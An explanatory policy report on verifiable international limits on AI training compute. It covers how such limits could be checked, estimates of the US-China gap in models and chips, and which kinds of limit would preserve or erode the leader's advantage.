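# How AI capability races affect willingness to accept verifiable compute limits

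## What is a verifiable limit on training compute, and what does it mean to be ahead?

A verifiable compute limit is a ceiling on the computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, with checks that let each party confirm that the others are complying. Several research groups have proposed such a ceiling as a way to slow or stop work on AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. It would have little effect unless it included the United States and China, which are home to most of the leading developers and whose governments have so far treated advanced AI largely as a contest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that a state which restrains itself alone may give its rival an advantage, and that lawmakers in both countries appeared to be backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. Compliance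 checks address only part of that fear, because a government that trusts them completely may still dislike how the limit affects its position in the race.

### Why count operations?

Current AI models consist of billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers in tiny steps to improve the model's output, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can work out the total in advance by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice (their utilisation) and the running time in seconds. People write these totals in shorthand, such as 1e24 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

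People worry about what AI models can do rather than how much computation they use. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists. A rule that takes effect only once a dangerous model exists comes too late. A developer does know beforehand how much compute a training run will use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that outsiders can also detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, that governments can restrict access to the chips, and that operations, unlike ideas, can be counted.

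Training with more compute has generally produced more capable models, but the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that better training methods cut it by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, it falls 500-fold in a little under six years, so a run of 1e24 FLOP would then match the capability that took 5e26 FLOP at the start, a common estimate for the largest training runs of 2025. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself.

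Developers can also improve capability outside the main training run. Drawing on earlier research by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists several ways to get a stronger model while staying under a compute limit. A developer can train an existing model further, enlarge it after its first training, or use distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a larger one. It can also let a finished model do more computation on each question, which researchers call inference scaling. Inference scaling is the hardest of these for a training cap to cover, because the extra computation happens during ordinary use.

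As a result, a model's performance can differ greatly from what its training compute would suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3e24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues place it near the state of the art in August 2025, when the largest runs used more than a hundred times as much compute. Training compute is therefore a rough guide to how two particular models compare, though a better guide to what a developer cannot do without many chips.

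### Limits and thresholds

Some laws already set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a developer takes on duties. Training above a threshold remains legal. Under the EU AI Act, as Ansari summarises it, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 1e26 operations and requires developers above it to make disclosures and report incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 also set a reporting threshold, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Regulators rely on the compute figures that developers report, and Ansari found no independent technical means of confirming them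 in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

A compute limit forbids training runs above a set size. The same figure can serve as a limit or as a trigger for other rules. Crossing 1e25 FLOP brings extra obligations in Europe, while one proposal for a global "pause button" would make training illegal at that point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with ceilings from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP. A ceiling of 1e24 would ban runs of a size that developers had already used to train 50 to 100 models by mid-2025. A ceiling of 1e27 would have been higher than the largest estimated run of that year.

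No government is known to have accepted a binding cap on training compute. In April 2026 Ansari classed the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 by the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues, describes arrangements that would still need more research, testing and discussion with the authorities. China does face a limit of sorts, because the United States restricts the advanced chips that Chinese companies may buy. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to rented chips. Suppliers now need a licence to equip any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), according to ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. China never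 agreed to that cap, and the cap does not restrict American developers' own training.

### A worked example: 1e24 FLOP and 16 chips

The most detailed draft of a verifiable limit is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. In their November 2025 draft, the United States and China lead a coalition, and each holds a veto. Members ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP, apart from approved exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Models that predate the agreement may receive no more than 1e23 FLOP of further training. Restrictions on AI research are meant to slow algorithmic progress, which would otherwise let developers train more capable models within the same compute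 limit. Members get 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed that threshold by accident.

Simple arithmetic shows what 16 unmonitored chips could do. An H100 performs about 1e15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at 50 percent utilisation the cluster manages:

16 × 1e15 × 0.5 = 8e15 FLOP per second

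At 8e15 FLOP per second, a 1e24 FLOP training run would take 1.25e8 seconds, or about four years. A 5e26 FLOP run would take about 2,000 years. Scher and colleagues get two years for the 1e24 run because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed.

Larger clusters use up that margin quickly. The table repeats the four-year calculation for bigger sites and gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of how easily outsiders could find a site whose owner doesn't try to hide it. The times assume constant utilisation of 50 percent.

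| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to 1e24 FLOP | Time to 5e26 FLOP | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years | Not assessed |
| 100 | 8 months | 320 years | Very hard: it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years | Hard: its cooling equipment resembles a hotel's or hospital's |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years | Mostly, by satellite |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 4 months | Yes |

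The stricter the limit, the harder it is to verify. A hidden cluster of a thousand chips could break the 1e24 FLOP ceiling in about three weeks, and satellites would probably miss it. A violator would need some 32,000 chips to exceed a ceiling of 5e26 FLOP within a year. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

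### How would anyone check?

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that known chips do only what their owners claim, and satisfy themselves that no unknown chips are in use elsewhere.

The search for unknown chips starts with declarations. Each government lists its sites, and the others check for omissions using satellite images, power records, sales data, intelligence work and whistleblowers. States could already use most of these tools in 2025 with little preparation, but coverage is patchy. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Even a small fraction of those, if kept in one place, would be enough for a forbidden training run.

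Counting new chips is easier, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. In 2026 Ansari rated a chip registry "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips already in place and installing cameras to make sure that none left the building. Congress has taken up the Chip Security Act, an export control measure that would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking for exported chips. A House committee passed it in 2026 and a companion version went into the Senate's defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And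 AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, but neither step makes it law.

Inspection of data centres faces the fewest technical obstacles, and Ansari classes it as deployable now. An inspector can confirm that chips are present, or that they are switched off. Working out what running chips are computing is harder, and it brings the inspector close to commercial and military secrets, a familiar problem in arms control.

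Records of chip use offer one way around this problem. In compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre logs what its chips did, lets a verifier test the log, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. At the speeds used above, a run of 1e24 FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours, and a site with 10,000 chips produces 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so leaving even 8 percent of one month unexplained would allow a violation. Testing the log requires rerunning samples of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, and nobody has built one. Ansari reports that software that guesses the type of work from power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy with cooperative users, but researchers have not tested it systematically against people trying to fool it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually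 Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for recording the traffic between a cluster and the outside world as evidence of what the cluster did, but does not address undeclared chips.

The most ambitious option is hardware that can certify how it has been used. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. Together, the chip and processor could certify that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train without revealing the exact number, and tampering would wipe the secret keys that make the certificate credible. In 2026 this was still a research project. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the world's chips carried the feature. Devices outside the chip,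 for instance on the network cables, could arrive much sooner. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think several months of focused effort might be enough. But Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get around both kinds of device until the research is much further along.

Two assessments from 2025 seem to conflict. In July, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. In November, Scher and colleagues claimed that the agreement they drafted at MIRI would be technically sufficient if states implemented it immediately. Much of the disagreement is about access to data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the chips for work they insist on keeping secret. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would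 work inside the facilities, and operators would switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Governments willing to allow that much access could have had a crude regime for their declared chips in 2026, while others would have to wait for technology that did not yet exist. Under either approach, states could not be sure about hidden sites.

### Ahead in what?

People who talk about the AI race often treat "ahead" as a single quantity. Four are worth keeping apart.

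One side leads in model capability when its best models can do things that the other side's cannot. Test scores are the usual measure, but they cover only the models that a developer lets others test or chooses to report on.

A lead in chips means having more computing power to train and run models. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the 20.2 million leading chips to China, or about 5.5 percent. This count is by owner, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it doesn't adjust for how powerful each chip is. ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute.

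A lead in algorithms means getting more capability out of the same compute. This kind of lead is the hardest to observe because companies guard their methods. Outsiders mostly infer it by comparing a model's performance with its training compute.

Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate it at about six months for the nearest Chinese company if the United States paused alone. Catch-up time can differ from the raw lead, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Suppose the raw lead is eight months. A follower that has relied on the leader's publications and model outputs (called diffusion) might need a year to catch up, because it may slow down as it draws level and runs out of things to copy. A follower expecting a large delivery of chips might need only four months.

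A country can be ahead on one of the four and behind on another. Suppose country A leads in chips and trains its models with ten times the compute of country B, while B leads in algorithms by two years. At a threefold gain per year, B's lead is equivalent to nine times the compute, so the two countries' best models would be nearly equal. How long either country could keep a small lead in capability would depend on whether A can learn B's methods faster than B can obtain more chips.

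In practice, it is unclear whether China leads in algorithms. It trails far behind in chips, yet DeepSeek came close to the frontier with a training run of 3e24 FLOP. But Scher and colleagues also count OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an American model trained with about 5e24 FLOP, among the near-frontier models of 2025, so efficient training was not unique to China. A company that distilled a rival's models would also look efficient when judged by training compute, even if its own methods were no better.

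## How large is the American lead over China, and how is it perceived?

Most estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. The gap in computing power is far wider, at roughly 16 to 1. A government will accept or refuse a compute limit based on what it believes about its position, not on these figures alone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an American lead of about seven months and expects that the incentives to sign could change considerably if the gap were different.

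### The gap in model capability

The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered another Chinese model in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July.

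| Comparison | Period or release date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: best Chinese against best American model | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI: best open-weight against best closed model | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| scaling01: Kimi K3, on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
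| scaling01: Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

All six figures are backward-looking. Epoch AI calculates the raw lead for each day as the time since the leading American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The raw lead reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. It can keep growing between Chinese releases and then drop suddenly when a new Chinese model comes out. When the series ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lead was about eight months.

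The open-weight figure measures the gap between open-weight and closed models, which is slightly different from the gap between Chinese and American ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anybody can download and run them, while the leading American ones are closed. The two gaps therefore tend to move together, but an American open-weight model would count on the lagging side. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds that the open-weight gap moves in cycles, widening when one company makes an advance and narrowing as the others work out how it was done. The time open models take to match the first closed model has halved with each generation. Because of these cycles, the gap will look very different just after an advance than it does a few months later.

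CAISI's larger figure for DeepSeek has more to do with the choice of tests. It estimates capability in the way an examiner might compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models and scaled the scores so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten. DeepSeek's own technical report, which used tests that DeepSeek picked, showed V4 roughly level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public. DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent against 78 percent for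 GPT-5.5 on PortBench, a private programming test, and 97 percent against 100 percent on a public set of mathematics problems.

Kimi K3 shows the same sensitivity. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to short programming problems and to tasks in which a model acts on its own with software tools, and K3 does well at both. The ECI estimates each test's difficulty from the results and gives less credit for success on easier tests. scaling01 prefers the ECI for that reason, but calculated K3's preliminary ECI score from the few results available within days of the launch.

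Percentages in news reports are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The October figure compares the scores of DeepSeek's latest model (81.1) and Anthropic's best (83.4) on a single test, LiveBench. As the mathematics problems show, models with similar scores can differ greatly in ability. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

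For cyber tasks alone, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 falls at the low end of that range, as the model's cyber skills matched those of an American model released four months earlier. These estimates don't cover models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff could use its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement, so measuring by release dates understated the American lead in that case.

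For a pause or a cap, catch-up time matters more than the raw lead. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and projected that it would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's announcement, with a likely range of 9 to 14 months. That is about twice K3's raw lag. This projection still doesn't measure true catch-up time, because the trend includes diffusion from new American models, which an American halt would cut off.

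### The gap in chips

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, China owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest American cloud companies, and its share had been falling. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises the share they can use to a little over 6 percent.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to 1 in total computing power and 50 to 1 in production, presumably counting American-designed chips made in Taiwan. It projects that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

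80,000 Hours reports that Chinese models are six and a half months behind American ones, half the gap of about 13 months that researchers it cites would expect from compute alone. It attributes the difference to distillation from American models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times the chips would. Those two estimates are consistent, since a 16-fold disadvantage is four doublings and four times the chips would make up two of them.

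The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months, but a count of messages doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. scaling01 accepts that distillation helps but says nobody knows by how much, and suggests that following is also easier because the leader has already shown which directions work. The future size of the gap depends heavily on how much Chinese progress relies on access to American models. SemiAnalysis doubts that any advance stays secret for long, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

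### What the two sides say

In a television interview on 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He gave no figure for the lead in models. He said that China's domestic chip effort was "probably many years behind" and that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they could buy under licence. The low orders are weak evidence either way, because Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off buying H200s to protect its own chip industry.

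Other prominent Americans have described a much narrower lead. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put it at six to nine months and warned that every month counts. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, said that China was "nanoseconds behind". Anthropic describes Chinese developers as "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models and says that a shortage of compute limits their ability to keep up. All three describe the race as close, but they disagree about chip sales. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, Huang wanted to sell more of them to China, and Sacks, despite his warning, pushed to loosen the restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

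Chinese companies also present the gap as small. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Moonshot published 35 test results for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 on 12. Similarly, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, reports a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily chose that number selectively, though an American financial news company had published the same one four days earlier.

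Perceptions of the American lead can change faster than measurements of it. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an eight-month lead might have disappeared. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 behind the leading models. In 41 tasks that involved attacking known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

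Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. But when Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks Americans discount the test results because they suspect China has some other advantage that will soon matter. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and China is still short of advanced chips. People also point to researchers returning to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

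Qian's account of Washington is based on conversations during one trip, not a survey. If the account is right, though, a bigger lead would not by itself make the United States more willing to accept a limit, because the lead considered safe would grow too.

### Is there a race to win?

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that neither country can win, because AI, unlike the race to the Moon, has no end point. Being first also gives only a short lead because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. The release still showed everyone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. In business, customers can easily switch to a cheaper model.

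The argument has limits, some of which Arbel and Tokson discuss. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. An AI system able to improve itself might also turn a small lead into a large one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because chips and electricity would still hold back progress. scaling01 is more worried. The length of programming task that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, and at that rate a model seven months ahead can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long. A country with superhuman AI programmers might gain a lot in seven months, even if its rival caught up afterwards.

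This disagreement matters for compute limits because the leader gives up little by agreeing to a cap if leads are always brief, but may give up a decisive advantage if a lead can compound. In the second case, the follower also has a strong reason to want the cap before the lead compounds. American policy has so far followed the view that leads can compound. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

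### The missile gap

Governments have misjudged a race before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In August 1958 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the idea by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

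The supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union was not real. Photographs from the first spy satellites helped bring the American estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers in September 1961, and the true number was about four. Kennedy had already asked Congress in March to speed up the Polaris missile submarines and double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles, even though Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, had told reporters in February that he saw no missile gap. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The supposed gap contributed to the build-up by making restraint look dangerous, though the armed forces also had their own reasons for wanting more missiles.

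A mistake like this can make an arms limit appear to favor the wrong side. A freeze on long-range missiles in 1961 would have preserved an American advantage, but anyone who still believed in the missile gap would have expected it to preserve a Soviet one. American officials know more about Chinese AI than their predecessors knew about Soviet missiles, because they can download and test the leading Chinese models. They know much less about unreleased models and hidden chips.

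### What the public thinks

In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64 percent of US adults said that AI was developing too fast. The poll result doesn't measure how many would support a legal ceiling on training compute, how many would still want one if they thought China would break it, or what the public in China thinks. Finke considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, where polls exist, but notes that most countries have little data.

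A survey experiment could test the effect of the race directly by telling a random half of the participants about competition with China and then asking everyone about the same compute limit. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest is one that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in June 2018 as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults. They randomly assigned people to read different arguments about an AI arms race with China, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers of such a race. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Those who had read about the risks of an arms race favoured cooperation more strongly than investment. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about inspections or limits on training, and they ran the survey more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

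## Which kinds of limit preserve a lead, and which erode it?

A government could favour one compute limit and reject another, because some limits would preserve the leader's advantage and others would remove most of it. An agreement could cap the compute used in each training run, halt all new frontier training, cap each side's total chips, hold the two sides' chip stocks at a fixed ratio, or cap how fast those stocks grow.

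### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower, so it can use 1e27 FLOP on a training run and the follower can use 1e26. Suppose also that the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency, is then 2e27 for the leader and 1e26 for the follower, a ratio of 20 to 1.

With a ceiling of C FLOP per run, the ratio for new models becomes:

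2 × min(C, 1e27) / min(C, 1e26)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. At a ceiling of 1e25, both sides can carry out the largest legal run, so they differ only in algorithms and the ratio falls to 2 to 1. If the follower then learns the leader's methods, the ratio falls to 1 to 1. A ceiling of 3e26 would restrict only the leader and give a ratio of 6 to 1. Ceilings of 1e26 and 1e25 both give 2 to 1, even though the lower one allows a tenth of the compute.

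An equal percentage cut, by contrast, preserves the lead. If both sides shrink their largest runs by 90 percent, the leader stays ahead by 20 to 1, or by 10 to 1 if its algorithms spread. A halt also leaves the ratio at 20 to 1, because each side keeps the models it has and trains nothing new.

For chips, the result depends on the wording. The table assumes that the largest run grows or shrinks with a side's stock of chips.

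| Limit | Leader's advantage in chips | Leader's advantage in algorithms | Models already trained | Effective compute, new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1e25 FLOP per run | Stays, but no longer allows larger runs | Decides which new models are better | Leader keeps its better ones | 2 to 1 |
| Halt to new frontier training | Can change if purchases continue | Has no effect until training resumes | Gap frozen | No new models; 20 to 1 for old ones |
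| Same number of chips for each side | Disappears | Stays | Leader keeps them but can run fewer copies | 2 to 1 |
| Freeze at present stocks | Stays at 10 to 1 | Stays | Leader keeps them | 20 to 1 |
| Fixed ratio of 10 to 1 | Stays at 10 to 1, while both stocks may grow | Stays | Leader keeps them | 20 to 1 |
| Same percentage growth each year | Stays at 10 to 1 | Stays | Leader keeps them | 20 to 1 |
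| Same number of added chips each year | Shrinks | Stays | Leader keeps them | 5 to 1 after five years |

In the last row, one side starts with 10 million chips and the other with 1 million. Each adds 1 million a year, so after five years they have 15 million and 6 million.

A ceiling on training runs leaves the leader's extra chips free for other work. If the ceiling is 1e25 FLOP, a leader with 1e27 FLOP of compute could train 100 models at the ceiling, while a follower with a tenth as much compute could train ten. The leader could also serve ten times as many customers, or run its models ten times as long on each hard question. Only a limit on the chips themselves would affect all of these uses.

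### What would each side ask for?

If both governments cared only about their relative position, the leader would ask for a halt, equal percentage cuts or a fixed ratio. The follower would ask for a ceiling, preferably at 1e26 FLOP, which would not constrain it at first because that is the largest training run it can manage. It would also want shared research, and perhaps restrictions on using the leader's existing models, which a limit on new training doesn't cover.

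A freeze on chips, which the leader prefers, would be easier to verify than the ceiling the follower wants, because counting chips is easier than finding out what they are computing. This gives the leader another argument for its terms.

Each side also has to compare an agreement with what would happen without one. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the generous assumption that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will raise its output from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. It still projects that the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia is growing faster. If Chinese leaders believed this, a freeze at present stocks would look better to them than the table suggests, since it would stop the gap from widening. The United States would be giving up a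 larger future lead. If Chinese leaders instead expected their country's factories to catch up, they would have good reason to refuse the same freeze.

The leader may not think it needs an agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States could control frontier development through its own laws, at least for a while, if export controls and very strong security around its models preserved its lead.

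### How better algorithms wear down a ceiling

A fixed ceiling would not reduce the leader's advantage immediately. In the example, each side's first model under the 1e25 ceiling would have less effective compute than its own best existing model: a hundredth as much for the leader and a tenth for the follower. Both sides would therefore keep using their old models, and the leader would still be ahead by 20 to 1.

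If algorithms then improve at the same rate on both sides, the follower's new models match its old best after a tenfold improvement, and from then on it gains on the leader. After a hundredfold improvement, the leader's new models match its own old best, and the ratio has fallen to 2 to 1. The ceiling then no longer keeps capability below its starting level. How long this takes depends on the yearly efficiency gain, which is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

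| Yearly efficiency gain | Follower starts to gain | Ratio reaches 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

Published estimates span this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3-fold but cites newer work that puts the gain at about 6-fold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. Because these estimates differ so much, negotiators could not tell whether a fixed ceiling would last one year or six.

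*From AGI to ASI* also multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold in computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending and 3-fold in algorithms, for a total of about 11-fold. A ceiling on training runs would cancel the first two gains for any single model once a developer reached it, but the 3-fold gain in algorithms would continue.

Efficiency in running models also matters, especially for a cap on chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools four estimates, giving most weight to the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, and finds a gain of about 2.5-fold a year (range 1.5 to 7.5). At the central figure, a country with a fixed stock of chips could get 2.5 times as much work from its AI models each year as the year before.

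Negotiators could respond by lowering the ceiling. To offset a 3-fold yearly gain, a ceiling of 1e25 FLOP would have to fall to 3.3e24 after one year and to about 4e22 after five. If the ceiling fell exactly as fast as algorithms improved, new models would never overtake the old ones and the leader would stay ahead by 20 to 1, as it would under a halt. A leader that had to accept a ceiling should therefore want it low and falling, while the follower should want a fixed number.

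A falling ceiling would also become steadily harder to enforce, which is one reason Scher and colleagues combine their ceiling with restrictions on research. They list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their agreement. But the example suggests the lead in existing models would last for some time if the research restrictions worked, since members could keep using those models. The United States would mainly give up the chance to extend its lead.

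### Would a limit on compute slow the algorithms too?

If algorithms need large amounts of compute to improve, a compute ceiling might also slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise weaken it. The best evidence for this is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements on small models and added estimates for the rest, but could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

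They argue that most of the difference comes from improvements that help more at larger scale. They found that the LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending these trends to 2023 training budgets gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88 percent of that gain.

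If this is right, limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress considerably. A low ceiling might also shrink the leader's advantage in algorithms, because methods that work twice as well at 1e27 FLOP might be only slightly better at 1e25. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so applying the results to frontier models is a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out the reasoning methods that developers have introduced since 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares real models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute, but it had too few suitable models to test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale.

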